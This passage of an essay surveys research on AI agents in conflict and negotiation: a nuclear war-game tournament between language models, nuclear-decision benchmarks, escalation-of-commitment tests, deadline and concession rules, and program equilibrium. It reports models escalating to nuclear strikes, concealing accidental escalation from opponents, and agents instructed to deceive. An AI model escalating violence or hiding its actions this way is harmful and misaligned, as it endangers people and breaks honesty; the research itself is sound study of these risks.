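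The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. Claude usually carried out its threats and GPT-5.2 often did not, but their success rates were almost the same, at 29 and 27 per cent. This is some evidence against Zegart's hope that more credible threats would shorten disputes, at least between these models.

### What the deadlines changed

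Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 9 | 12 |
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2's median peak on the ladder | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
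| GPT-5.2's wins and losses against other models | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Claude's wins and losses against other models | 6–0 | 2–4 |

A peak of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. A peak of 900 lies between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning before striking them. GPT-5.2's average action rose much less than its peak, to about the same level as Claude's. So under a deadline, GPT-5.2 was no longer unusually restrained, but it wasn't more aggressive than the others on average.

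The deadline games were shorter partly because they had to stop by turn 20, so they couldn't average 21.6 turns. Half of them ended more than two turns early, when one side won outright, and the rest ended at the deadline or within two turns of it.

Random accidents also raised the peaks. Every action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that this had happened. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent about one. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Putting those choices in place of the accidents lowers its median peak under a deadline from 900 to about 790, so most of the rise remains. (Gemini was the only model that chose 1,000 deliberately.)

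A more serious problem is that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. In the games without a deadline, the models were defending their alliances or their standing as a great power. One deadline scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation". Another said that losing would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders, and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to this language as much as to the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

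The scenario about a race for mineral deposits is the most useful here because its stakes were economic. Whoever held more territory on turn 15 would get all the deposits. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, noted that no turns remained to recover, and won by using a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne also mentions early rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. They would be a nearly ideal comparison, but his list of games without a deadline includes none from that scenario.

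On balance, the deadlines probably did matter, for a reason that has little to do with language models. When the leader takes everything at a fixed moment, the side that is behind has nothing to lose by gambling just before it. This is the position of the leader in Goemans's theory who expects the same punishment after a small defeat as after a ruinous one. (Deadlines in commercial bargaining, where both sides can still sign something before time runs out, are another matter.)

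### Could giving way have paid?

Payne's simulation kept a single score, the balance of territory. In each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. The main exception was that threats against cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A lead of 5 points won the game outright; otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the losses mattered only if they later affected territory.

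In Fearon's model, the bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. The score here counted no such losses, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could have been better for both. One of the eight conceding options was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, but the other side had no way to accept, and the proposal counted as a low choice that gave up ground to any higher one. A person who understood the scoring, however tired, would also have had no reason to concede.

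The models evidently played for the score. In one game, Claude described its lead of 3.98 points as close to total victory. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to surrender, or that they treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The scoring is a simpler and sufficient explanation.

The result still has some value. The models didn't see the numbers, and the story described cities about to be destroyed, so a player who cared about the story might have conceded a little to save them. No model did so in roughly 650 choices. This shows that the models put winning above the fictional victims, but not that they would refuse a settlement that left them better off.

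The game that GPT-5.2 played against itself comes closest to a conflict between tireless agents. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side conceded anything or went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. By the end the balance had moved by about half a point, which was enough to decide the winner under the rules. Nothing in those 40 turns suggests that the game would have ended soon without the turn limit.

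### Single decisions in other tests

In war games from 2024, summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five language models escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In the closest successors to Payne's tournament, models make one decision at a time and don't play a conflict through to its end, so these studies test his findings only in part.

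*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and each chose an actual strike in less than 2 per cent.

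Some versions of these scenarios added two sentences, one saying the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These additions increased GPT-5.2's share of nuclear answers by 4.2 percentage points. That is much smaller than the change in Payne's tournament, which suggests that alarming language doesn't explain all of the tournament result. However, the comparison is imperfect, because a model answering one question is in a different position from one that has been losing for fifteen turns.

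The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Two models that fight to the end in one run of a war game might therefore act quite differently in the next, and Payne's 21 games are too few to show how often this happens.

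Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of the benchmark's questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or not, the models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's ladder had no option for a conditional offer, but these models often made one when they could.

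In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single choice in the last round of a contest over a resource. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against one that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The instructions said that the nuclear-armed country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in all 90 of its English-language runs, including those in which its side already held 55 per cent of the resource to its opponent's 10 per cent and would have won without launching. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was behind, but never when it was level or ahead.

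When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs with its side already ahead. When the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent. Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the best move, so, like Payne's, it can test whether a model holds back when that means giving up certainty, but not whether it would settle. The results do cast doubt on Payne's suggestion that training gives GPT-5.2 a lasting reluctance to take the final step.

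### Throwing good money after bad

A model might also keep fighting because it has already lost so much. People who have put money or effort into a failing project tend to put in more, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the theory of endurance contests, contestants ignore past losses when deciding whether to stay. If agents did the same in practice, they would lack one of the habits that keep people in a losing fight.

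Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested this in 6,500 trials with one OpenAI model, o4-mini. They adapted a classic experiment in which people made investment decisions for an imaginary company. In the basic version, the model plays a finance executive who gives 10 million dollars to one of two company divisions. It then learns how that division did over five years and divides another 20 million dollars between the two. The table shows the results when the first investment turned out badly.

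| The model's situation | Support for the failing division |
|---|---|
| Decides alone, having made the first investment itself | 23% of the new money |
| Decides alone, after a predecessor's investment | 26% of the new money |
| Advises an executive who wants to reinvest | Backs the plan in none of 500 trials |
| Two copies: an executive and an adviser | Keep backing it in 46% of trials |
| Two copies: equals who decide together | Keep backing it in 99% of trials |
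| Decides alone, with career and savings tied to the division | 69% of the money |

The model performed best when it decided alone. In the original experiment, people spent the most on a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model spent slightly less on a division it had chosen than on one someone else had chosen.

The rest of the table is hard to reconcile with Barkett and colleagues' description of the model's behaviour as sound reasoning about costs and benefits. As an adviser, the model rejected every plan to reinvest in a failing division, but it also backed only 13 per cent of plans to move the money elsewhere. When the division was doing well, it backed moving the money away in 86 per cent of trials.

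The figure of 99 per cent for two equals would be alarming if it were reliable, since companies and armies may well have agents confer before they decide. But the experiment's published numbers are inconsistent. The averages for the two groups imply that 73 per cent of the money went to one division overall, while the paper gives 49 per cent. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to say only that discussion between copies might make matters worse.

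In the last setting, the model played an executive who had championed one division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. On average, it gave that division 69 per cent of 50 million dollars. Some of this may not be bias, because a person whose savings depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it. Leaders who started a war and will suffer personally if it fails are in a similar position. An agent has no savings, but it can play a character who does, as this model did when instructed.

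A warning in the prompt may not reliably reduce escalation of commitment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three other models on four kinds of judgement error, including this one, and found that prompts meant to reduce the errors made the answers slightly worse. That result combines all four kinds, so the effect on escalation of commitment alone could be different.

### Language models in a war of attrition

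Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, had language models play the war of attrition, using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The prize was worth 5 to each player, and both had to surrender at step 30. The games tended to end early, even before any special training.

The game's costs make this seemingly encouraging result hard to interpret. Staying in cost 2 for the first step, and the cost halved with each step after that. A player could therefore wait forever at a total cost of 4, which is less than the prize. By the simple rule that the concession rate equals the running cost divided by the prize, each side should have a 40 per cent chance of giving in at the first step and only a 2.5 per cent chance at the fifth. Continuing gets easier with time, which is the opposite of fatigue, so such games should either end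 within a few steps or run to the limit.

Some games ended early, but a fair number of games between untrained models ended with both players surrendering, mostly near the limit, so both suffered the losses of a long game and neither won. Training the models towards the game's theoretical solution eliminated these double surrenders. Some of the apparent endurance was also an artefact, because the program treated any unusable answer as a decision to continue, and an opponent could not have told whether a player had chosen to continue or had malfunctioned.

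### People against machines in a live auction

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a much larger contest of this kind, with 1,395 people in Britain. Each played 30 rounds against the same opponent, either another person or an AI agent. In each round, the two players bid in steps of 5 for a prize of 100 points. Only the player who was behind could stop the round. Both then paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder got the prize.

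The trap is the same as in the dollar auction. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. In the typical pair, the average closing price over the 30 rounds was 50 points. In 14 per cent of pairs, that average exceeded the prize's value. The rules may have encouraged some of this overbidding, because players received a bonus for finishing with a positive balance but no penalty for a negative one, so anyone far enough behind had nothing more to lose by bidding.

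Ferraz and Houf varied what they told people about their opponent independently of whom they faced, without telling anyone anything false. Hearing that the opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 per cent of the prize. Hearing that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 per cent. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no clear effect.

When they were behind, people who had heard about an optimising machine answered its bids about as often as others did, so the bids don't show that they gave in sooner. But they raised their own bids less often when they were already ahead. Ferraz and Houf suggest that pushing further may seem futile against such an opponent. People had been told that the machine was skilled, not that it was tireless, so they might respond differently to one they believed would never stop.

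Facing an agent also lowered the median price by 9.3 per cent of the prize, regardless of what people had heard. But both players finished the 30 rounds ahead in only 5.1 per cent of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9 per cent of human pairs. Two people sometimes settled into an unspoken truce and took turns winning at low prices, which pairs with an agent seldom did.

The reason lies largely in how Ferraz and Houf built the agents. Both agents learned from the bids of 206 human pairs, only 28 of which had finished with both players ahead, so they had few truces to copy. They couldn't adapt to the person they were playing. They also never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while already in the lead. A differently designed agent might have learned to take turns.

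These agents were built to concede when the human data suggested that a person probably would, rather than to hold out as long as possible. Ferraz and Houf also designed them to bid at a human pace, though they were somewhat slower, with a median of 1.07 seconds against 0.68 for people. Their inputs included the round number and how far the session had progressed, so if the people in the training data had grown tired of bidding towards the end, the agents could have learned to bid less then too. Prices fell over the 30 rounds in every group, but people learning to avoid the trap would explain that equally well. An agent trained on human behaviour may therefore reproduce some of the effects of fatigue without being tired, and its designer could remove them by leaving out those two inputs.

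## Can deadlines, budgets and concession rules do the work of fatigue?

The bidding agents in that auction experiment used the round number, so their designers could have made them bid less as the session went on. Designers of a negotiating agent could likewise set an end date for talks, cap what the agent may spend, or write a formula that makes it concede more each round. People have long imposed deadlines and fees on each other in this way, so there is human evidence to start from.

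### People under a deadline

Settlements bunch just before time runs out. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and another 13 per cent on the day of the trial. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found the same bunching in laboratory bargaining in 1988. It persisted when they changed the game in ways that altered the terms of the deals.

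Time pressure also makes people concede. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) pooled more than 70 bargaining experiments and expressed each effect as a correlation. Time pressure had a correlation of 0.43 with how quickly people settled, the highest of any factor tested. Its correlation with how much they yielded ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so it accounted for 7 to 29 per cent of the variation. The strongest correlation came from an experiment that gave people 45 seconds instead of 90 and paid them by results. One of the two weakest came from an experiment in which people lost a point for every minute of talking and were not competing for money.

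Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, combined earlier experiments and found that high time pressure makes concessions and agreements more likely. The effects were weaker against an inflexible opponent, so deadlines may help less when people bargain with an agent that won't budge.

But a deadline can be too tight. When pairs of Turkish students had to divide a salary budget, 4.5 per cent failed to agree in ten minutes and 31 per cent failed in 90 seconds, although 90 seconds was still enough time for several offers.

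Deadlines also change who gets what. Gneezy and colleagues had one player offer another a share of 25 tokens and raise the offer after each refusal. If both care only about money, the player receiving offers should get 24 tokens when there is no deadline, because the other will always prefer raising the offer to ending the game with nothing. With a deadline, the player making offers can wait until the last second and offer 1. The average accepted offer fell, but only from 13.3 tokens with no deadline to 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one minute. The share of games that ended in a deal also fell, from 87 per cent with no deadline to 80 per cent with three minutes and 78 per cent with one.

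There is much less evidence on tired negotiators, and it doesn't show that they simply give in. Clare Anderson and David Dickinson reported in 2010 that people who had gone 36 hours without sleep were more likely to refuse an unequal offer, even though refusing lost them money. Hurrying may also harm negotiations. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) argues that people short of time rely on rules of thumb and find fewer deals in which each side gives way on what matters less to it.

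### A deadline in seconds or in turns

A deadline can affect an agent only if the agent takes account of it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate the terms of a job offer, such as salary and holidays. Each pair had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up as much time as a person would need to say it. All the agents learned the total time at the start, and some also received a countdown with every message.

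Sehgal and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, negotiate with and without a countdown. The copies reached a deal in 32 per cent of talks with the countdown and 4 per cent without it. Offers were about equally generous, but agents with the countdown were far more likely to accept them. When the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, 98 to 100 per cent of talks ended in a deal.

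The agents with a time limit could exchange enough messages to agree. Without a countdown they exchanged 6.7 on average, and five had been enough for 99 per cent of pairs with a turn limit. They kept bargaining until time ran out, as if they would always have another message.

A short note with every message, telling the agents that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, produced more deals than the countdown showing the exact time left. The note never changed, so it gave the agents no information about how much time remained. Such a note is useful to a principal who wants a quick settlement, but a rival might be able to put the same words in its own messages.

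Other prompts had mixed effects. When Sehgal and colleagues told GPT-5.1-chat-latest to estimate the remaining time itself, its deal rate rose from 2 to 36 per cent, more than with a countdown. The same instruction slightly reduced GPT-5-mini's rate, from 16 to 14 per cent.

| Model | Deals, total time only | Deals, with countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31% | 32% |
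| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0% | 3% |

Only five of the ten models and settings that Sehgal and colleagues tested showed a clear benefit from the countdown. Some of the low figures have little to do with deadlines. GPT-5, for example, spent so long reasoning that its negotiations averaged only two and a half messages. A second scenario was so hard that no pair reached a deal without the countdown and at most 5 per cent did with it, so it is weak evidence on whether the result applies more widely. Nobody ran the same test on people, who might also lose track of a deadline they heard only once. Newer models may keep better time, but for now limiting the number of turns is safer.

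### Formulas for giving way

Programmers of automated negotiators had an answer to this long before language models existed, which was to make the offers themselves depend on the deadline. In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published a family of such formulas. In a simple version, an agent that has to finish by round T will, by round t, have given up this fraction of the distance between its opening offer and its limit:

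(t / T)^(1/β)

When β is below 1, the agent concedes little until close to the deadline. This is called a Boulware strategy, after a General Electric executive who made unions one offer and stuck to it. When β is above 1, the agent makes large concessions early.

Suppose a seller opens at 100 and will go down to 60, while a buyer opens at 40 and will go up to 80. They have ten rounds, and the seller speaks first in each. The seller is stubborn, with β = 0.25, and the buyer is yielding, with β = 2.

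| Round | Stubborn seller asks | Yielding buyer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 52.6 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 61.9 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 68.3 |
| 6 | 94.8 | 71.0 |
| 7 | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| 8 | 83.6 | 75.8 |
| 9 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

An agent of this kind accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. At the start of round 9, the seller is about to ask for 73.8, so it accepts the buyer's offer of 75.8. Any price from 60 to 80 would have suited both sides, so the stubborn seller gets almost four-fifths of the gain. Two yielding agents would have settled at 69 in round 6, and two stubborn ones at about 66 at the start of round 10.

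By round 10 each side has reached its limit, so the offers have crossed if the limits overlap, and the talks stop without a deal if they don't. The outcome is certain within ten rounds, however tireless the agents are, but only if they work to the same deadline. Suppose the buyer is stubborn too and has planned for twenty rounds. By round 10 it has covered only 6 per cent of the distance to its limit and offers 42.5, so the seller leaves, even though both could have accepted a deal.

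The monotonic concession protocol, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described in the 1990s, doesn't need a deadline. In every round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. Each must either repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other side. They reach a deal when one agent's proposal offers the other at least as much as it asked for. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end without a deal.

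Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and A asks for 90 while B asks for 70. Their demands exceed the total by 60. If the smallest allowed concession is 1, the talks can last about 60 rounds at most, because every round either narrows the gap or ends the talks.

The protocol doesn't specify which agent should yield. Rosenschein and Zlotkin used a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930. Each side calculates what share of its demand it would lose by accepting the other's terms. A would drop from 90 to 30, a loss of 67 per cent, and B from 70 to 10, a loss of 86 per cent. These percentages are also the highest risk of breakdown that each side should accept by holding out. A's is lower, so A yields. It lowers its demand to 69, just enough to make B's percentage the lower one. B then lowers its demand to 68, and after about twenty concessions they meet at 50 each.

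Under Zeuthen's rule, the side that stands to lose more from a breakdown concedes next, rather than the side that tires first. An agent that refuses to concede when its turn comes doesn't win, because its rival also repeats its own proposal and the talks end. The rule's weakness is that each side has to know what the deals are worth to the other, so an agent can concede less by convincingly claiming that it has little to lose from a breakdown.

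Language-model agents can follow rules like these, but there isn't much evidence yet that they need such rules to reach a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two models bargain either freely or under a protocol with fixed types of message. All the talks under the protocol succeeded, but so did 97 per cent of one model's free talks and 93 per cent of the other's. With 30 talks in each condition, the difference is only one or two talks. A separate program that checked each message against the rules before passing it on was more useful, because it made the outcomes less variable for both models. A principal could use such a checker to stop an agent from taking back a concession.

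These rules guarantee an end to the talks, but not always to the conflict. A buyer and a seller who break off talks each go elsewhere, but two armies are still there after their negotiators break off, so the protocol's clean break leads to another round of fighting. A limit meant to end a war has to apply to the fighting as well as to the talks.

### Fees and budgets

One such limit is an artificial cost. In the endurance contest over a prize of 100, two agents that each cost 0.1 a day to run held out for 500 days on average. Charging each side a fee of 0.9 a day would bring the average back to 50 days, and a fee of 4.9 would reduce it to 10.

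Each side still expects to pay 50 in total, but with a fee of 4.9, only 1 of that goes on running the agent and the other 49 goes to whoever collects the fee. A court or a charity can put the fee to use, which no one can do with soldiers' exhaustion. The fee shouldn't go to the opponent, because if each side pays the other, the two fees cancel out and neither has a new reason to leave.

The experimental evidence on penalties of this kind is encouraging. In *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, people bargaining over several periods agreed earlier when the prize shrank from one period to the next. The weak effect of losing a point a minute in Druckman's collection suggests that the penalty has to be large enough to matter. An agent also has to take the penalty into account, and somebody has to be able to collect it. A court or an online marketplace can do that, but two states at war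 have no authority above them to collect it.

A budget is simpler because it stops the agent when the money runs out, whether or not the agent cares about money. But budgets are seldom equal. Suppose each day costs 1 and both sides know that A can afford 40 days and B can afford 30. A is sure to outlast B, so B has no reason to start. The contest ends at once, without waste, and the richer side takes everything. Human fatigue is unfair too, but it affects rich and poor alike, and a poor country with determined soldiers can outlast a rich one, as North Vietnam did.

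Equal limits avoid this, but the result then depends heavily on what happens when both run out. Suppose both sides can stay for up to 30 days, and a third party then divides the prize equally between those still there. Neither will leave early, because a side that stays to the end loses at most 30 and gains at least 50. Each side ends up 20 ahead, compared with zero in the contest without a limit. With a limit of five days, each would end up 45 ahead.

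If both sides lose the prize after 30 days instead, the result is much worse. Each side still has a 1 per cent chance of quitting each day, so in 55 per cent of contests both are still competing at the deadline and get nothing. Giving the whole prize to whoever is ahead at the deadline is also dangerous because it rewards a last-minute gamble, as in the nuclear simulation.

### Mandates and their renewal

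A mandate gives an agent authority for a fixed period, after which the agent has to stop unless its principal renews the mandate. This regularly returns the decision to a person, who can get tired of the conflict and see the losses so far, though it doesn't make the agent any keener to settle. The mandate has to lapse when nobody acts, because a busy principal may never review one that renews automatically.

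An expiring mandate fails as a limit if the principal keeps renewing it. Unlike a mine whose battery has run down, a mandate can always be extended for another month. An opponent who expects a renewal will disregard the expiry date. The 60-day period that the United States and Iran set in June 2026 was extendable from the outset, and it brought no settlement.

Extending a deadline can sometimes help, though. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) models two parties for whom some delay is useful, because the losses it causes make them more forthcoming with information. A deadline can make them stop conceding for a while and resume at the end, in which case a longer deadline hurts them, or stop conceding for good, in which case a longer one helps. A principal who has to decide halfway through whether to extend the deadline couldn't tell these cases apart, because nobody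 is conceding in either.

Having a principal may also change how a negotiator responds to pressure. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment in which time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves. Whether it had that effect depended on whether they had to answer to constituents. Most of the human evidence on deadlines comes from people bargaining on their own account, so it may be too optimistic about agents that act for someone else. (Software doesn't fear its principal's anger, but its instructions may tell it to act as if it did.)

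### Waiting for the last moment

When neither side loses much by waiting, a deadline gives both a reason to do nothing until it arrives. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) analyse automated agents that each have a firm deadline which the other doesn't know. In their model, the only equilibrium is for both to wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything. Neither can offer a compromise before then, because an offer would suggest that its deadline is close, and the other would do better by waiting. In most cases patience doesn't affect the result. The agent with the discount factor of 0.99, which took 92 per cent from an impatient human in Rubinstein's model, would get nothing here if its deadline came first.

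Srivastava and Aqlan's program conceded along a Boulware curve in its price negotiations, then, just before the last round, named a price at the very edge of what the opponent could accept. In the final version, opponents took that price in 216 of 246 attempts, and the program typically kept 99 per cent of the gain from the deal. Accepting was better for the opponents than getting no deal, but an agent that always accepts for that reason will get almost nothing from any rival that knows it.

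An agent can protect itself by making its deadline known. If B knows that A will be gone on Friday, B has to hurry too, because B also loses the deal then. Don Moore found in experiments published in 2004 that human negotiators expect to do worse if they reveal a final deadline, when in fact they do better, because the other side concedes faster. However, a software agent can announce a false deadline as easily as a true one, and its rival knows this.

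### A random end

Parties can also delay a settlement because both are too optimistic. In the model in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* (Yildiz 2004), chance decides who makes each offer, and whoever makes the last one before the deadline can take nearly everything. Suppose each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of making that last offer. Together they expect 1.6 times the prize's value, so no division today can satisfy both. If the prize loses 1 per cent of its value each day and the deadline is 30 days away, they will wait all 30 days and lose 26 per cent of the value. They would settle at once only if the deadline were more than about 47 days away.

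Yildiz's remedy is to make the deadline random, so that talks might close at any moment between 4.50 and 5.10 instead of at exactly five o'clock. A party can profit from the last moment only if it is still negotiating then, but by the time it can be almost certain that the end is near, the talks have most likely already closed. Neither side wants to risk that, so neither wants to wait until just before that point either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start. Yildiz proves that the parties then agree almost immediately, provided that they can make offers very often and that bargaining power can shift quickly from one side to the other.

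Software easily meets the condition about frequent offers. Whether it meets the one about bargaining power depends on where that power comes from. Power that comes from the right to make the next offer can shift with every message, but power that comes from a larger army or more money does not. Yildiz also notes that in some other models, a random end doesn't stop the parties from waiting.

A constant risk that talks will close is the easiest substitute for fatigue to build. Suppose talks have a 10 per cent chance of closing after each round, which would leave the agents with nothing, and one agent can accept a deal worth 50 now. It should hold out for another round only if it expects at least 56, because 0.9 × 56 is about 50. A fixed deadline ten rounds away gives it no such reason to settle in round 1. But under the constant risk, if the agents need five rounds to find a good deal, 41 per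 cent of talks will close before they get there. About one talk in 200 will still be open after 50 rounds, so a designer who needs certainty must also add a final cut-off.

A secret end also has to be random, because an agent that plays thousands of games can learn a hidden but fixed limit and wait for it as it would for any other deadline. In games with no announced end, Srivastava and Aqlan's program assumed a 3 per cent chance of closure per round, but the hidden limit was always near round 100.

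## Can proof, binding commitments and mediators bring a settlement without attrition?

A deadline or a random cut-off can end talks, but the sides may disagree just as much afterwards. Fighting sometimes removes the causes of the disagreement. Battles bring the sides' expectations closer together, and destruction can leave so little to seize that a surprise attack is no longer worthwhile. Agents that can prove facts about themselves and bind their own future actions might get the same results without a war.

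### Sharing verified facts

In the earlier example of private information, A wanted at least 0.50 of the prize, while B, whose hidden weapons gave it a 0.7 chance of winning, wanted at least 0.55. If B can prove that the weapons exist, A lowers its estimate of its own chance of winning to 0.3 and, allowing for losses of 0.10, will settle for anything above 0.20. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A between 0.20 and 0.45 to war.

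B may still refuse, because the proof could show A how to defeat the weapons. If that cut B's chance of winning to 0.4, A could push B down to a share of 0.25, so B would do better to keep its secret and fight for an expected 0.55.

B could instead disclose conditionally. A would first commit to accepting 0.40 of the prize, and to not using what it learns, if B proves that its chance of winning is 0.7. B then gets 0.60 by disclosing, and A gets twice what it could expect from a war against B's weapons. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have worked out a general theory of conditional disclosure, including conditions under which agents can reach efficient deals without a mediator. But B has to know that A's promise is binding, so conditional disclosure solves the problem of private information only if the commitment problem is solved too.

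B could also disclose less. An inspector that both sides trust, whether a person or a program, could examine the weapons and report only that B's chance is at least 0.7.

There is another reason for secrecy. If A makes the final offer and knows that B will settle for just over 0.55, A will offer no more than that, and B gains almost nothing from having proved its strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties in this position, who would lose their gains if the other side knew everything. It finds that a party that can choose which evidence to show can do almost as well as one that committed in advance to a rule about what to reveal. But some possible outcomes leave that party worse off than if it had no evidence to show, presumably because the other side treats silence as a bad sign.

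Cryptography can at least stop a party from changing a claim after making it. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender first hands over a coded message that reveals nothing, and later a key that can reveal only what was originally sealed. Two sides could each seal an estimate of their own strength and open both together, so neither could adjust its figure after seeing the other's. The scheme doesn't ensure that the estimates are true, so someone still has to inspect the weapons.

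Verified disclosure therefore works best for things one can inspect, such as stocks, budgets and an agent's instructions. B can prove that it has a weapon much more easily than A can prove that it has no other weapons. It is even harder to prove how patient the people behind an agent are, and they may not know this themselves.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way for agents to bind themselves. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other before acting. Suppose two agents, A and B, must decide simultaneously whether to hold fire or attack. The table gives A's payoff first.

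| | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets one more point by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 point each instead of the 2 they could have had.

Now suppose both sides submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, hold fire; otherwise attack." The two copies match, so each side gets 2. If A switches to any other program, B's program detects the difference and attacks, so A gets at most 1, which it can get by always attacking. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own. Unlike Leventoğlu and Slantchev's players, these two sides don't have to destroy anything before a surprise attack stops being worthwhile.

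The program is fragile, because it would attack if B's copy had even one extra comma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program called DupocBot. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will not attack it. If it finds one, it holds fire, and otherwise it attacks. No opponent can exploit it as long as its logic proves only true statements.

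Two copies of DupocBot hold fire against each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, as Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This result is less obvious, since each copy seems to need a proof about the other first. Their argument uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies hold fire". If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find it and hold fire, which would make the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this theory in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer.

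Nobody can prove much about a language model with billions of parameters, but a model can write a short program and let the program act for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing how well models read such programs. The models were shown 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with comments and informative names removed, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. An error rate of about one in eight is too high if a single mistake allows a surprise attack, though newer models can presumably do better.

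Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But the programs read each other's code mainly in the first round. After that, the agents mostly reacted to how their opponents had played. This is ordinary reciprocity, which depends on a history that two sides fearing a first strike don't have.

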